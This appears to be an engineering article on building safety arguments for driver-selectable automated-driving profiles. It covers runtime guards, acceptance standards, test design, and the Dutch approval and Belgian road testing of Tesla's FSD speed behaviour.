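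| | Calm | Normal | Revised Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Off | On | On |
| Car reaches the lane line after | 1.3 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Driver starts to correct after | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |

The slowest profile is the only one in which the car leaves its lane before the driver reacts. Ford's BlueCruise has a similar abrupt change at 80 mph, where hands-free driving ends.

Other hazards can be worse in a mild setting. A car in Calm is more exposed to rear-end collisions from faster traffic. UNECE warns that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise, so a smooth, uneventful profile may have the least attentive drivers.

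Developers can fix this by choosing the worst setting for each hazard separately. For the invented car, the worst setting would be revised Fast for a stopped car ahead, and Calm for a steering fault or a collision from behind. Shared parts, such as the radar, then have to meet the worst profile's standard in every car.

### Arguing each setting separately

A manufacturer can avoid comparing risks by writing a complete argument for each of the three profiles. It then also has to prove that the driver can't select anything else. Murphy and colleagues give the general rule that splitting a claim about a set into claims about its parts is sound only if the parts cover the whole set.

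Writing a separate argument for each configuration is feasible for three profiles but quickly becomes impractical with separate switches. A car with *n* on-off switches has up to 2ⁿ configurations, so ten switches could require 1,024 arguments.

Separate arguments also don't cover changes between profiles. Suppose a driver in revised Fast is 1.2 seconds behind a car that keeps driving at 73.5 mph, and then selects Calm. If the driver's car slows at 1 m/s², it takes about 7 seconds to widen the gap to 2.0 seconds. During that time the screen shows Calm, but the argument for Calm does not apply, because the car does not yet have the gap that the argument depends on. The manufacturer needs a further argument for each change of profile. There are six such changes among three profiles and 306 among 18 combinations.

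### Proving an outer limit

The third approach is to put a guard, a small, separate program, between the driving software and the car. The guard overrides any command outside fixed limits, whatever the driver has selected. For the invented car, it could cap the speed at 13 per cent over the detected limit or 73.5 mph, whichever is lower, and reject any plan with a following gap under 1.2 seconds.

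*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one established design, the Simplex architecture. A capable but untrusted controller normally drives while a monitor checks its behavior. If the monitor flags that behavior as becoming unsafe, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. A related design, the safety filter, corrects individual commands.

This approach suits learned driving policies, because engineers can inspect a guard even if they can't inspect the network it guards. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most published work on such policies offers measured safety improvements rather than formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need run-time limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using guards alongside testing and verification where complete verification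 isn't feasible.

The manufacturer has to prove that the guard always enforces its limits, that its measurements are right, that no setting can change the limits, and that everything within the limits is acceptably safe. The last is the hardest to prove. The limits still contain a worst point, so the manufacturer also needs the other two kinds of argument, though the guard narrows the range they have to cover.

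Guards also have drawbacks in use. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters introduce chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. A car following almost exactly 1.2 seconds behind another might brake and release repeatedly, which would confuse the traffic behind. A Simplex design restricts the capable controller to situations from which engineers have certified that the trusted one can recover, so a cautious certificate makes the car drive more cautiously.

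A guard is reliable only while its assumptions hold. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) explains that a safety filter keeps acting outside its intended operating conditions but no longer guarantees anything. For example, if the camera misreads a speed-limit sign, the guard will enforce the wrong limit without indicating an error.

A single argument for all settings also fails if a setting can change the safety limit. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, used a language model to turn a user's wishes into safety limits for a simulated car on ice. Measured safety was between 96 and 100 per cent whether the user asked for aggressive or cautious driving, and fell as low as 94 per cent when the user wrongly described the road as dry. But the method also lets the user's request change the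 safety limit, such as how far the car may stray from the lane centre. If an aggressive request widens the limit, the same percentage supports a weaker safety claim. For a safety case, a setting should only change how the car drives within a fixed limit.

| Approach | What the manufacturer must prove | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst setting | No other setting carries more risk, for each hazard | Every car meets the worst profile's standard | A milder setting is worse |
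| Separate arguments | Each profile is safe, and the list is complete | Work multiplies with each switch | Changes between profiles |
| Outer limit | The guard works, and everything inside is safe | A second, trusted program and cautious driving | Wrong inputs or conditions |

A manufacturer can combine approaches in one safety case. For the invented car, a guard can limit the speed and gap, a worst-setting argument can cover the braking hazards within those limits, and separate arguments can cover driver monitoring, since its rules differ by profile.

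### What safety cases for product families offer

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before driving profiles, because manufacturers sell families of related products with different options. Habli and Kelly (2010), in *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines*, list four ways in which an option can change a safety argument. All four apply to driving settings:

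- It changes the context. A speed offset does this.
- It changes the hazards or their size. Automatic lane changes add a hazard that Calm lacks.
- It changes which safeguards are present, as a switch for emergency braking does.
- It changes how a safeguard works. In Calm a camera alone can check attention, while Normal also requires hands on the wheel.

Their solution is to split the safety case into modules, some common to every product and some variable, and to connect them through contracts. A contract states what one module needs and which other module provides it. They tried this on a control system for aircraft engines that could have either of two kinds of air sensor. Both versions used the same claim, that sensor readings reach the engine controller safely. The contract linked this claim to an argument about the engine's data bus for one kind of sensor, and to an argument about redundant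 pipes for the other. Each choice had a note, which they call an obligation, that tied it to the design option it depended on.

Later researchers automated much of this work. De Oliveira, Braga and colleagues built a tool that generates the modules and tried it on a family of hybrid braking systems (*Supporting the automated generation of modular product line safety cases*, 2015). Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2019) proposed using formal contracts to build one safety case for a whole product family. Murphy and colleagues added a tool that identifies which parts of the argument need revision when the family changes, and used it on a line of medical devices.

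Contracts also work well for driving profiles. All profiles can share the claim "something stops the car in time when the car ahead brakes hard". In the Calm profile, the contract links this claim to modules about the software and the driver, while in the revised Fast profile it links the claim only to the software module.

Other parts of the approach transfer poorly because a factory option usually stays fixed, while a driver can change profiles at 70 mph. An engineer checks the obligation attached to an engine sensor before selecting it, and somebody then reviews the resulting safety case. Neither step happens when a driver selects a profile. Drivers also differ, and those who choose a fast profile may be less attentive than those who don't. Habli and Kelly call their approach unsuitable for novel, complex applications in poorly understood domains, and a learned driving policy in mixed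 traffic fits that description.

Conditional safety certificates address one of these gaps, the choice made while the system is running. Schneider and Trapp developed them for systems that change in use. Before release, engineers write the certificate as a set of guarantees, each with the conditions it depends on, and the machine checks those conditions continuously. The guarantees available at any moment can therefore change without altering the certificate's structure.

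Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to the method, describes a factory robot with several speed modes, which are similar to driving profiles. A faster arm takes longer to stop, so faster modes need a longer guaranteed time before a person could reach the arm. A laser scanner provides this guarantee, on the assumption that people move at 1.6 metres a second. Ignoring the scanner's own delays and tolerances, a mode that takes half a second to stop requires 0.8 metres of clear space, and one that takes a second requires 1.6 metres.

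For the invented car, a certificate could turn the conditions for using revised Fast, such as a clear view and no work zone, into checks that the car makes continuously. If any check failed, the car would switch to Calm. The robot can stop when it loses a guarantee, but the car needs about 7 seconds to reach Calm's speed and gap. The checks therefore have to cover the road ahead, so that the car leaves revised Fast before the bend or work zone begins.

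### Choosing the acceptance standard

A manufacturer must define "acceptably safe" before it can show that a profile qualifies. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the principles that ISO 21448 offers for defining it. One is positive risk balance, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines as a lower risk of injury and death than in a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. Another, GAMAB (from its French initials), requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones.

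These principles don't specify what to compare a profile with. It could be the average driver, the same car without the function, or the car's default setting. The choice can determine which profiles a manufacturer may sell. Suppose average drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some large distance, while owners of the invented car have 80 when driving it manually and 50 when using Calm. The number of crashes for the other profiles can then be calculated using the power model with an exponent of 4.

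| | Calm | Normal | Revised Fast | Original Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes over the same distance | 50 | 73 | 82 | 143 |
| Safer than the average driver (100)? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safer than the same car driven manually (80)? | Yes | Yes | Narrowly no | No |
| No worse than the default, Calm (50)? | Yes | No | No | No |

Comparison with the average driver is the most lenient test, partly because the average includes old cars without emergency braking. It is even more lenient if the manufacturer also averages over profiles. If customers drive 60 per cent of their miles in Calm, 30 in Normal and 10 in original Fast, the whole fleet has 66 fatal crashes and passes comfortably. If original Fast rises to 50 per cent of miles and Calm falls to 20, the fleet has 103 and the same software fails. The comparison also isn't very persuasive to the public. *Community Driving-Safety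 Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average.

The strictest standard requires every setting to be as safe as the default, which would rule out almost any speed offset. This strictness may be right for a setting with little benefit, such as a very short following gap, but it would also forbid Normal, which in this example is safer than manual driving. A manufacturer could also weaken the standard by making a faster profile the default.

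The best of the three comparisons is with the same car driven without the function, made separately for each profile. It measures the function's effect, and a good result for Calm can't make up for a bad one for Fast. The comparison should include the manual driving of all owners of the car. If the manufacturer compared a fast profile only with the manual driving of people who choose it, a profile for reckless drivers could pass because its users also drive recklessly without the function.

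The standard should also apply at each level of injury severity, so that fewer minor injuries can't offset more deaths. For unsupervised systems, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the system's injury rate by a safety factor and requires the result to be below the human rate at every level.

A maximum crash rate is a global criterion, and nobody can confirm that a car meets it until the car has driven a great distance. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore pairs global criteria with scenario-based ones, such as stopping for a stationary car from a given speed. The argument below uses both.

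### The full argument for the invented car

The argument covers Calm, Normal and revised Fast. It leaves out original Fast because no workable limit on glances exists for that setting. It also requires changing the cruise control so that it responds to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

1. Goal: in every profile that the driver can select, the car and its supervising driver together are acceptably safe.
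2. Context: divided highways with speed limits up to 65 mph. In work zones, on wet roads and where the view is short, only Calm is available.
3. Context: "acceptably safe" means that in each profile, and at each level of injury, people are hurt less often than when owners drive the same car manually on the same roads.
4. Strategy: show that a guard bounds all profiles, that the software handles each hazard within those bounds, and that the driver is a working backup wherever the argument relies on one.
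5. Goal: the guard holds speed to 13 per cent over the detected limit and never above 73.5 mph, and rejects any plan with a gap under 1.2 seconds. Evidence: inspection of its code, and tests with deliberately bad commands.
6. Goal: the car detects the speed limit correctly or, when unsure, removes the offset. Evidence: road tests of sign reading and checks of the map.
7. Goal: the software brakes for moving and stationary vehicles at every speed the guard allows. Evidence: track tests in each profile.
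8. Goal: emergency braking stays on whenever a profile is active, and the system will not start without it. Evidence: inspection of the software that enforces this, and tests with failed sensors.
9. Goal: if the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s², the software stops in time without the driver's help. Evidence: the safe-distance formula, measured response delays and braking tests on worn tyres.
10. Goal: driver monitoring enforces each profile's limits on glances and withdraws the profile after repeated warnings. Evidence: camera tests with varied drivers, sunglasses and phones.
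11. Goal: if the software misses a stationary vehicle, at least 99 per cent of drivers who keep within those limits respond in time. Evidence: simulator trials in each profile.
12. Goal: before an automatic lane change, the car signals long enough for the driver to stop it. Evidence: trials that time how long drivers take to cancel one.
13. Goal: after a change of profile, the stricter monitoring rules stay in force until the speed and gap match the new profile. Evidence: tests of all six changes.
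14. Assumption: the hazard analysis found every hazard that matters.
15. Goal: the manufacturer compares injuries in each profile with line 3 after release, and withdraws any profile that fails. Evidence: the monitoring plan and a tested way to disable a profile remotely.

Lines 5 and 8 describe things that should never fail, so one counterexample disproves them. Lines 7 and 11 are statistical and can still hold after some failures.

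### Attacking the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt an argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that unstated assumptions can lead to false confidence, so a reviewer should check the fifteen lines for omissions as well as errors. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, says the team should either refute each doubt or accept that it is right and change the argument or the system. The top claim is unsupported until the team has dismissed every doubt or openly accepted that it remains. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording doubts so that later reviewers can follow them.

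The most serious doubt concerns lines 7 and 8. Suppose the cruise control misses one stationary car in 1,000, and emergency braking misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss only one car in 100,000. But they share a radar and a camera, so the cars that one misses are likely to be hard for the other to detect. If emergency braking misses half of the cars that the cruise control missed, both miss one car in 2,000, 50 times as often. The track tests may be sound, and the error would be in multiplying their results. SCSC advises reviewers to challenge the part that is wrong, which here is the link between evidence and goal. The repair is to test emergency braking on the cases that the cruise control missed, or to give it a separate sensor.

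Line 9 has almost no margin in revised Fast. With braking of 6 m/s² on worn tyres, the software needs a gap of 1.18 seconds and has 1.2. If the tyres allow only 5.5 m/s², it needs 1.43 seconds, so Normal's 1.5-second gap is still long enough but revised Fast's is not. The manufacturer could lengthen revised Fast's gap to 1.5 seconds, but the setting would then differ from Normal by only 2 mph and would hardly be worth offering. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show that customers' cars can reliably brake at 6 m/s².

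Line 11 depends on how far the driver can see, and the glance limits assume 200 metres. With a view of 160 metres, a driver in revised Fast could take a permitted glance of 1.7 seconds, respond in 2.0 seconds and still hit a stopped car at about 52 mph. On such stretches, the car has to slow to 60 mph and warn after 2 seconds. Returning to Calm is not enough by itself, because the same problem arises there at a slightly lower speed.

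The argument also lacks a line covering the steering fault, for which Calm is the worst profile. The manufacturer could require hands on the wheel in bends, or add a backup steering system and a line claiming that it works.

| Line | Doubt | Reply or repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | On speed alone, revised Fast narrowly fails the standard (82 against 80) | Show that its stricter monitoring makes up the difference, or lower the offset |
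| 6 | The car can misread a sign and be confident about it | Use the lower of the map's limit and the camera's. Accept a small remaining risk that both are wrong |
| 8 | Emergency braking sometimes brakes for nothing, and drivers can't turn it off | Set a limit on false braking and test it in each profile |
| 10 | A driver can watch the road while thinking of something else | Line 11 measures responses, not just gaze |
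| 11 | Trial participants know that someone is watching, and may be more careful than people who choose revised Fast | Recruit regular users of each profile, and treat the rest of the doubt as open until road data arrive |
| 14 | Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete | Keep it as a stated assumption, and add any new hazard found in use |

Betschinske and colleagues describe an example limit on false braking from ISO 21448. Under this limit, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers average one such collision per million miles, the system may brake falsely at most once per million miles. The limit is cautious in one respect, since most false braking doesn't cause a crash.

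If the tests succeed, these repairs complete the argument for Calm and Normal. Revised Fast still lacks support for lines 3 and 9, so the manufacturer should release the car with just the Calm and Normal profiles, then add Revised Fast only if new evidence supports both lines.

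## Testing each setting before release

Most lines of the invented car's safety argument rely on a test as evidence, and revised Fast can't go on sale until tests support two of those lines. Engineers usually begin in simulation, then move to the test track, to public roads with trained drivers, and finally to trials with ordinary drivers. The later stages are more realistic but slower and more expensive, so engineers can test fewer combinations of settings in them.

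### Simulation and the test track

In a simulator, the driving software controls a virtual car, and engineers can replay one event under every setting. To study hard braking ahead, they might try 26 speeds from 60 to 85 mph, 11 gaps from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds and 10 levels of tyre grip. That makes 2,860 runs, which a few computers could probably finish overnight. The results show where crashes begin and how close each profile comes to that point.

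Simulation results depend on the numbers the engineers put in. If the simulated software starts braking after 0.5 seconds, the revised Fast setting needs a gap of 1.18 seconds on worn tyres and has 1.2. If the real car takes 0.7 seconds, it needs 1.38 and will crash. Simulated camera images may also lack the glare, dirt or odd-looking vehicles that make a real camera miss something. Simulation is good for comparing settings and finding the worst one for each hazard, but it can't show by itself that any of them is safe.

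Engineers can get the missing measurements on a test track. They fit worn tyres, drive the car behind a soft target shaped like another car, and record how soon the car brakes and how much room it has left. They can then run the same events in the simulator. If the results agree at several speeds and gaps, the simulator is more believable at the values in between.

Track tests are too few to show that a failure is rare. If the car brakes correctly in 30 runs out of 30, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than one run in ten. Showing that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, at the same confidence, would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Track tests also use an easily recognised target on an empty, well-marked road.

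### Supervised road driving

On public roads, trained drivers let the system drive and intervene when they have to. This exposes the software to situations that nobody thought to simulate. It is also the natural way to measure the speed and gap each profile actually keeps in traffic.

Even large-scale road driving before release provides little evidence about crash rates. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence for its European application, reports 993,940 miles of European test driving with FSD on and no collision caused by the system's performance. At the rates Tesla gives for European owners driving its newer cars manually, the same distance on the same mix of roads would produce about 0.25 major collisions. A system with the same major-collision rate as those owners would have had no major collision in the test about 78 per cent of the time, and one with three times that rate would have had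 none nearly half the time. Splitting the miles between three profiles would leave even less evidence for each.

More frequent events give an earlier signal. On small local roads in Europe, Tesla counted 37 emergency-braking activations in about 54,000 miles with FSD on. That is 683 per million miles, compared with 654 in manual driving, but the true FSD rate could plausibly be anywhere from 481 to 941. The miles also span two major software versions. On larger roads, activations were much rarer with FSD on than in manual driving.

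Tesla also made 611 drives on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. It counted more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and other features, and scored each as a pass unless the safety driver intervened. The pass rate was 99.2 per cent for junctions and 92.9 per cent for stop signs. Because the drives repeated the same routes, these encounters are weaker evidence than the same number spread over different roads.

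Fixed routes are well suited to comparing settings because a manufacturer can drive the same roads in every profile. Tesla sorted its results by weather and time of day, but it does not list speed settings among its categories.

### Trials with ordinary drivers

A trained test driver can't stand in for a customer who has owned the car for six months. In line 11 of the safety argument, the manufacturer claims that at least 99 per cent of drivers who keep within the glance limits respond in time when the software misses a stationary vehicle. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer must test 299 drivers with no failures, or 473 with one. Each driver can be surprised only once, so testing three profiles takes 897 drivers even if nobody fails.

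The manufacturer can test fewer people by fitting a curve to their response times. The claim then depends on the slowest 1 per cent, where there are the fewest measurements.

Trials like these need a driving simulator, because nobody can safely leave a stopped car in front of an unsuspecting driver on a motorway. But participants in a simulator are in no physical danger, and an hour-long session is too short for them to become complacent. Researchers can see how glances and phone use change with familiarity by lending cars out for several weeks, as Monfort and colleagues did in their speeding study, though few of those drivers will meet an emergency.

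The manufacturer can assign profiles at random and compare the groups to measure how the setting affects drivers, or let people choose their own profiles to learn what sort of driver picks the revised Fast profile. The safety case needs both kinds of trial, because a profile might make no individual driver less attentive and still attract the least attentive ones.

### Choosing cases when settings multiply

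Engineers can test every profile if the software offers only three, but separate controls allow 18 combinations of settings. Each combination has to be tested in four traffic events, on wet and dry roads, by day and at night. That makes 16 conditions per combination, or 288 cases in total. Testing with the emergency-braking switch both on and off doubles the total to 576.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of cases by covering every pair of values at least once instead of every full combination. It relies on the observation that many software faults depend on the values of only one or two settings. Three speeds and three gaps form nine pairs, so at least nine combinations are necessary. Nine are enough even with the emergency-braking switch included, so the 576 cases fall to 144. Each cell below is one combination.

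| | 2.0 s gap | 1.5 s gap | 1.0 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | Driver confirms lane changes, braking on | Automatic lane changes, braking on | Automatic lane changes, braking off |
| 71.5 mph | Driver confirms, braking off | Automatic, braking on | Driver confirms, braking on |
| 84.5 mph | Automatic, braking on | Driver confirms, braking off | Automatic, braking on |

The pairwise test set includes Calm, Normal and the original Fast, but no test combines 84.5 mph and a 1.0-second gap with emergency braking off. Pairwise testing is a reasonable way to look for unexpected software faults, but engineers have to add the dangerous combinations that the hazard analysis has already found.

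They should also test boundary values: the ends of each setting's range and the points just either side of a threshold. Tests at 64, 65 and 66 mph would have revealed that the invented car's original cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, and the same tests can now confirm the fix. They should do the same for any speed at which a protective function stops working or gets weaker, such as the highest speed at which emergency braking can still prevent a crash.

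Some boundaries depend on time rather than speed. For example, a test can have the car ahead brake 3 seconds after a switch from revised Fast to Calm, while the car being tested is still widening the gap.

### Between and beyond the named profiles

Engineers can't use tests of the named profiles to predict how a learned driving policy will behave at values in between. For example, a network might receive the profile as a number, with 0 for Calm, 0.5 for Normal and 1 for revised Fast. In tests at those three values, the car might keep gaps of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds, as intended, yet at 0.75 the gap might fall to 0.9 seconds.

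Drivers can't select 0.75 from the menu, but the car might pass through it if the software blends smoothly from one profile to the next, and a system that learns its owner's preferences could settle there. An irregular result between profiles also undermines any argument that the other settings are safe because the worst one is.

Tests beyond the permitted range, at 1.1 or 1.2, measure how much margin there is. If the gap falls to half a second just past revised Fast, a small shift during retraining could produce the same behaviour inside the range.

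The training data can also have gaps. Recordings labelled "fast" probably come mostly from motorways, so they may include very few examples of fast driving past a school. Engineers should therefore test each profile on every type of road where a driver can select it, even if few drivers would do so.

### What Euro NCAP's tests cover

Independent ratings only partly make up for gaps in a manufacturer's own tests. Since 2020 Euro NCAP has graded motorway assistance systems separately from its crash-test stars. Its testers drive towards stationary, slower and braking targets, and have other cars cut in front or leave the lane to reveal an obstacle. The grade also depends on how the system keeps the driver involved and what happens in an emergency.

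These tests vary the speed and the traffic, but the car gets one grade, not one for each profile. In its emergency braking tests, Euro NCAP puts adjustable functions at their middle setting, or the next later one if there is no exact middle. If testers treated the invented car's profiles the same way, they would grade the Normal profile. A manufacturer could then add a much riskier fast profile without affecting the car's grade.

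### RDW's examination of Tesla's system

An approval authority can examine a system more closely than a ratings programme can. RDW says its examination of FSD took more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours and 1,000 runs of its own testing, some of it in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD on, compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

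RDW published these totals but not the results, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. It has not broken the figures down by speed offset.

In April, ETSC asked for the evidence that FSD improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that new EU cars must already have. It also asked whether RDW had tested in other member states and at night, and how it had assessed drivers' overreliance after days, weeks or months of use. RDW later explained how much it had tested but did not answer those questions. It also softened its main claim, calling the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but "at least as safe" after a parliamentary debate in June.

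Tesla's published evidence is enough to answer a few of ETSC's questions. It lists test mileage in Germany, Spain, France and other countries, and the tests on fixed routes included night driving. It contains little about speed settings. Tesla requested five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, one of which lets the software raise its maximum speed to suit surrounding traffic. None of the five is for a speed offset that the driver sets, and only one of the eight studies is about speed.

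That study covered 708 moments when a test car in Europe was driving above the detected limit. After excluding slow traffic, Tesla found that the car was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles in 98 per cent of the remaining 680. But Tesla included only moments when another vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind, and a car stuck behind another can hardly drive faster than it for long. The study therefore supports the claim that FSD keeps pace with traffic, but can't show how fast it drives on an empty road or how often it speeds.

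### Reusing evidence from another version

RDW has warned that the American and European versions of FSD are not directly comparable, but Tesla uses FSD crash rates from North American customers in its application because the European test fleet had no crashes. It compares these rates with those of European owners driving manually. Tesla also uses North American data to argue that drivers stay attentive during lane changes, and notes that those cars had the North American driver-monitoring system.

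Results like these can suggest that a design works in principle. They count as evidence for the European car only if the safety case also argues that the differences in software, monitoring and roads don't matter. Settings make that harder to argue, because American drivers choose named profiles, so no group of them corresponds to Europeans who select a 10 per cent offset.

The same problem arises whenever a manufacturer retrains a network or adds a profile. Whether old evidence still counts depends on what it measured. For the invented car, the choices might be these:

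| Evidence | After retraining the network | In a new country | For a new, faster profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance on worn tyres | Reuse | Reuse if the tyres and roads are similar | Add tests at the higher speed |
| Inspection of the guard's code | Reuse if the guard is unchanged | Check the limits | Repeat if the limits change |
| Reading of speed signs | Repeat | Repeat | Reuse, but an error now does more harm |
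| Gap kept in traffic | Repeat | Repeat a sample | Repeat |
| Drivers' response times | Reuse if the car gives the same warnings | Check with local drivers | Repeat |

### The Belgian road test

Belgium recognised the Dutch approval, but the two countries have different traffic rules. In May 2026 Flanders let a single Tesla drive about 5,000 kilometres to look for differences from the Netherlands, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving (Supervised) Now Permitted in Belgium* (2026). The test was meant to cover trams, temporary signals at roadworks and bicycle streets, among other things, according to EVWire.

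A Brussels non-profit that promotes walking and cycling ran its own, much smaller test in July. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises the results, and Machnig (2026), on the German site Drehmoment, describes the method in more detail. The group used a Model 3 with FSD version 14.2.2.6 in standard mode, with the speed offset at 0 per cent and Contextual Max Speed off, so no setting should have made the car exceed the limit.

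The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with exceptions on major roads (be.brussels' *Brussels, City 30*). The group chose 29 sections where a 30 km/h limit interrupts a 50 km/h road, mostly near schools, and drove through them 59 times in total. The car exceeded the limit in 16 of the 29, at an average of 44 km/h. In signposted 30 km/h zones with no traffic to slow it down, it sped in 59 per cent of sections, at an average of almost 46 km/h.

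The cameras often read the sign correctly. The screen briefly showed 30 km/h at 15 of 21 zone signs, but the software adopted that limit only three times. In some recordings, the display returned to 50 after a third of a second. The driver saw the wrong limit in about 90 per cent of the Brussels sections. To check whether poor signs were the cause, the group drove seven of the routes in a Citroën C3, which has conventional sign recognition. The Citroën read all seven zone signs, while the Tesla showed 30 km/h on only one of those routes. Vlk adds in *Tesly s FSD ignorují třicítky a dál jezdí 50* that the Tesla's usual speeding warning never sounded while FSD was on.

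Line 6 of the invented car's argument claims that the car detects the limit correctly or removes the offset. To test this, engineers need to record whether the camera recognises the sign, which limit the software uses afterwards, and how fast the car drives. A test that counted only sign recognition would have given FSD 15 out of 21.

The results on cycle streets show why evidence from one country may not transfer to another. Belgian cycle streets have a 30 km/h limit, and cars may not overtake cyclists on them. Neither rule applies on Dutch cycle streets, so even perfect behaviour in Dutch tests would not have shown that the car could follow the Belgian rules. The car displayed 50 or 70 km/h on all six Belgian cycle streets the group tried, and reached 38 and 42 km/h on two of them. On one street it tried to overtake the same cyclist four times by Machnig's count and five by Vlk's, and the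 driver had to stop it each time. The car also exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 residential zones where the limit is 20 km/h.

The group did not try other offsets, but their effect on the car's maximum speed is easy to calculate. The stopping distances assume a 1.5-second response time and a dry road, as before.

| Speed offset | Maximum with the correct limit of 30 km/h | Maximum if the car uses 50 km/h | Stopping distance from the higher speed |
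|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 35 m |
| 10% | 33 km/h | 55 km/h | 40 m |
| 50% | 45 km/h | 75 km/h | 62 m |

A car obeying the real limit would stop in about 17 metres. FSD averaged 44 km/h, so it doesn't always drive at its maximum, but with a 50 per cent offset the rule would no longer have kept it from driving at 75 km/h outside a school.

A test this small can disprove a general claim, such as that the car obeys the speed limit whenever the offset is zero, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the car speeds. Even if the 29 sections were a random sample of such places, the true share would probably lie anywhere between 38 and 72 per cent. They were not random, because the group looked for places where the limit drops. The group also used one car with one software version on three dry days. Six cycle streets is a very small sample too, since Flanders alone has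 619 kilometres of them, according to Belga News Agency's *Two out of three of Flemish municipalities*.

The group has a cause to promote, but it published video of the failures and also reported that the car was generally careful and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. In *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, Landymore (2026) quotes the group's view that this behavior does not "offset" the speeding and the attempts to overtake.

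Tesla's fixed-route results on similar streets look far better. The car passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. Tesla used different roads from the Belgian group and also scored the tests differently. It recorded a failure when the safety driver intervened, so a car doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could pass if the driver let it continue. The Belgian group compared the car's speed with the legal limit, which is a better test of a speed setting because it doesn't depend on the driver's tolerance.

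Tesla could settle much of this with a short test. The offset is now capped at 10 per cent, so driving each of the 29 Brussels sections once at 0 and once at 10 would take 58 passes, compared with the 59 the group made in July.

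## Measuring safety by setting after release, and handling updates

Driving 29 streets twice can show whether a car obeys speed limits, but to measure how often people get hurt in each profile, the manufacturer has to track customers' cars over many millions of miles. Line 3 of the invented car's safety argument, which compares each profile with manual driving, depends on those measurements.

Suppose the manufacturer has sold 200,000 cars with only the Calm and Normal profiles. New tests have since strengthened the case for the revised Fast profile, which has a 13 per cent offset and a 1.2-second gap, and the manufacturer wants to add it through a software update.

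### What the car has to record

To calculate a crash rate for a profile, the manufacturer has to know how many crashes happened in it and how many miles people drove in it. For each crash, near miss or emergency-braking activation, the car should store at least the last 30 seconds, including:

- the selected profile and the time of the last change
- the speed limit that the software detected, and whether it came from the map or the camera
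- the speed and gap that the software was aiming for, and the actual ones
- where the driver was looking, any alerts, and any steering, braking or accelerator input
- the software version, and whether emergency braking was available

Classifying a crash only by the profile selected at the time can attribute it to the wrong profile. After a switch from revised Fast to Calm, the car needs about 7 seconds to widen its gap, and a crash in that time would be recorded under Calm. Tesla similarly counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. For the invented car, a crash within ten seconds after a profile change should count against the faster of the two profiles.

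Measuring exposure requires much less detail. With three profiles, three bands of speed limit, day and night, and light and heavy traffic, each car keeps 36 running totals of miles and uploads them once a month. These totals reveal far less about where people have been than a full log would.

### Gaps in the records

Ford designed the cars in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes without a recorder that stored whether Intelligent cruise control was on or which speed limit the car had detected. NTSB later criticised this function, but could only infer its state in the two crashes.

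Other data were missing by accident. In San Antonio the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. The data the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia the module worked but stored only two seconds of data from before the crash, and investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool to read it.

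Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB called. The data sent to Ford did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

American manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars may crash more often, but they also alert the company automatically, and Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its reported incidents this way. A manufacturer that detects more of its crashes looks less safe, so we can't use these counts to rank manufacturers, let alone settings.

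NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record whether the driver-assistance system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. This minimum list doesn't include the selected setting or the detected speed limit. European rules already require new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash, but a record that cruise control was on doesn't necessarily include the chosen speed offset or following gap.

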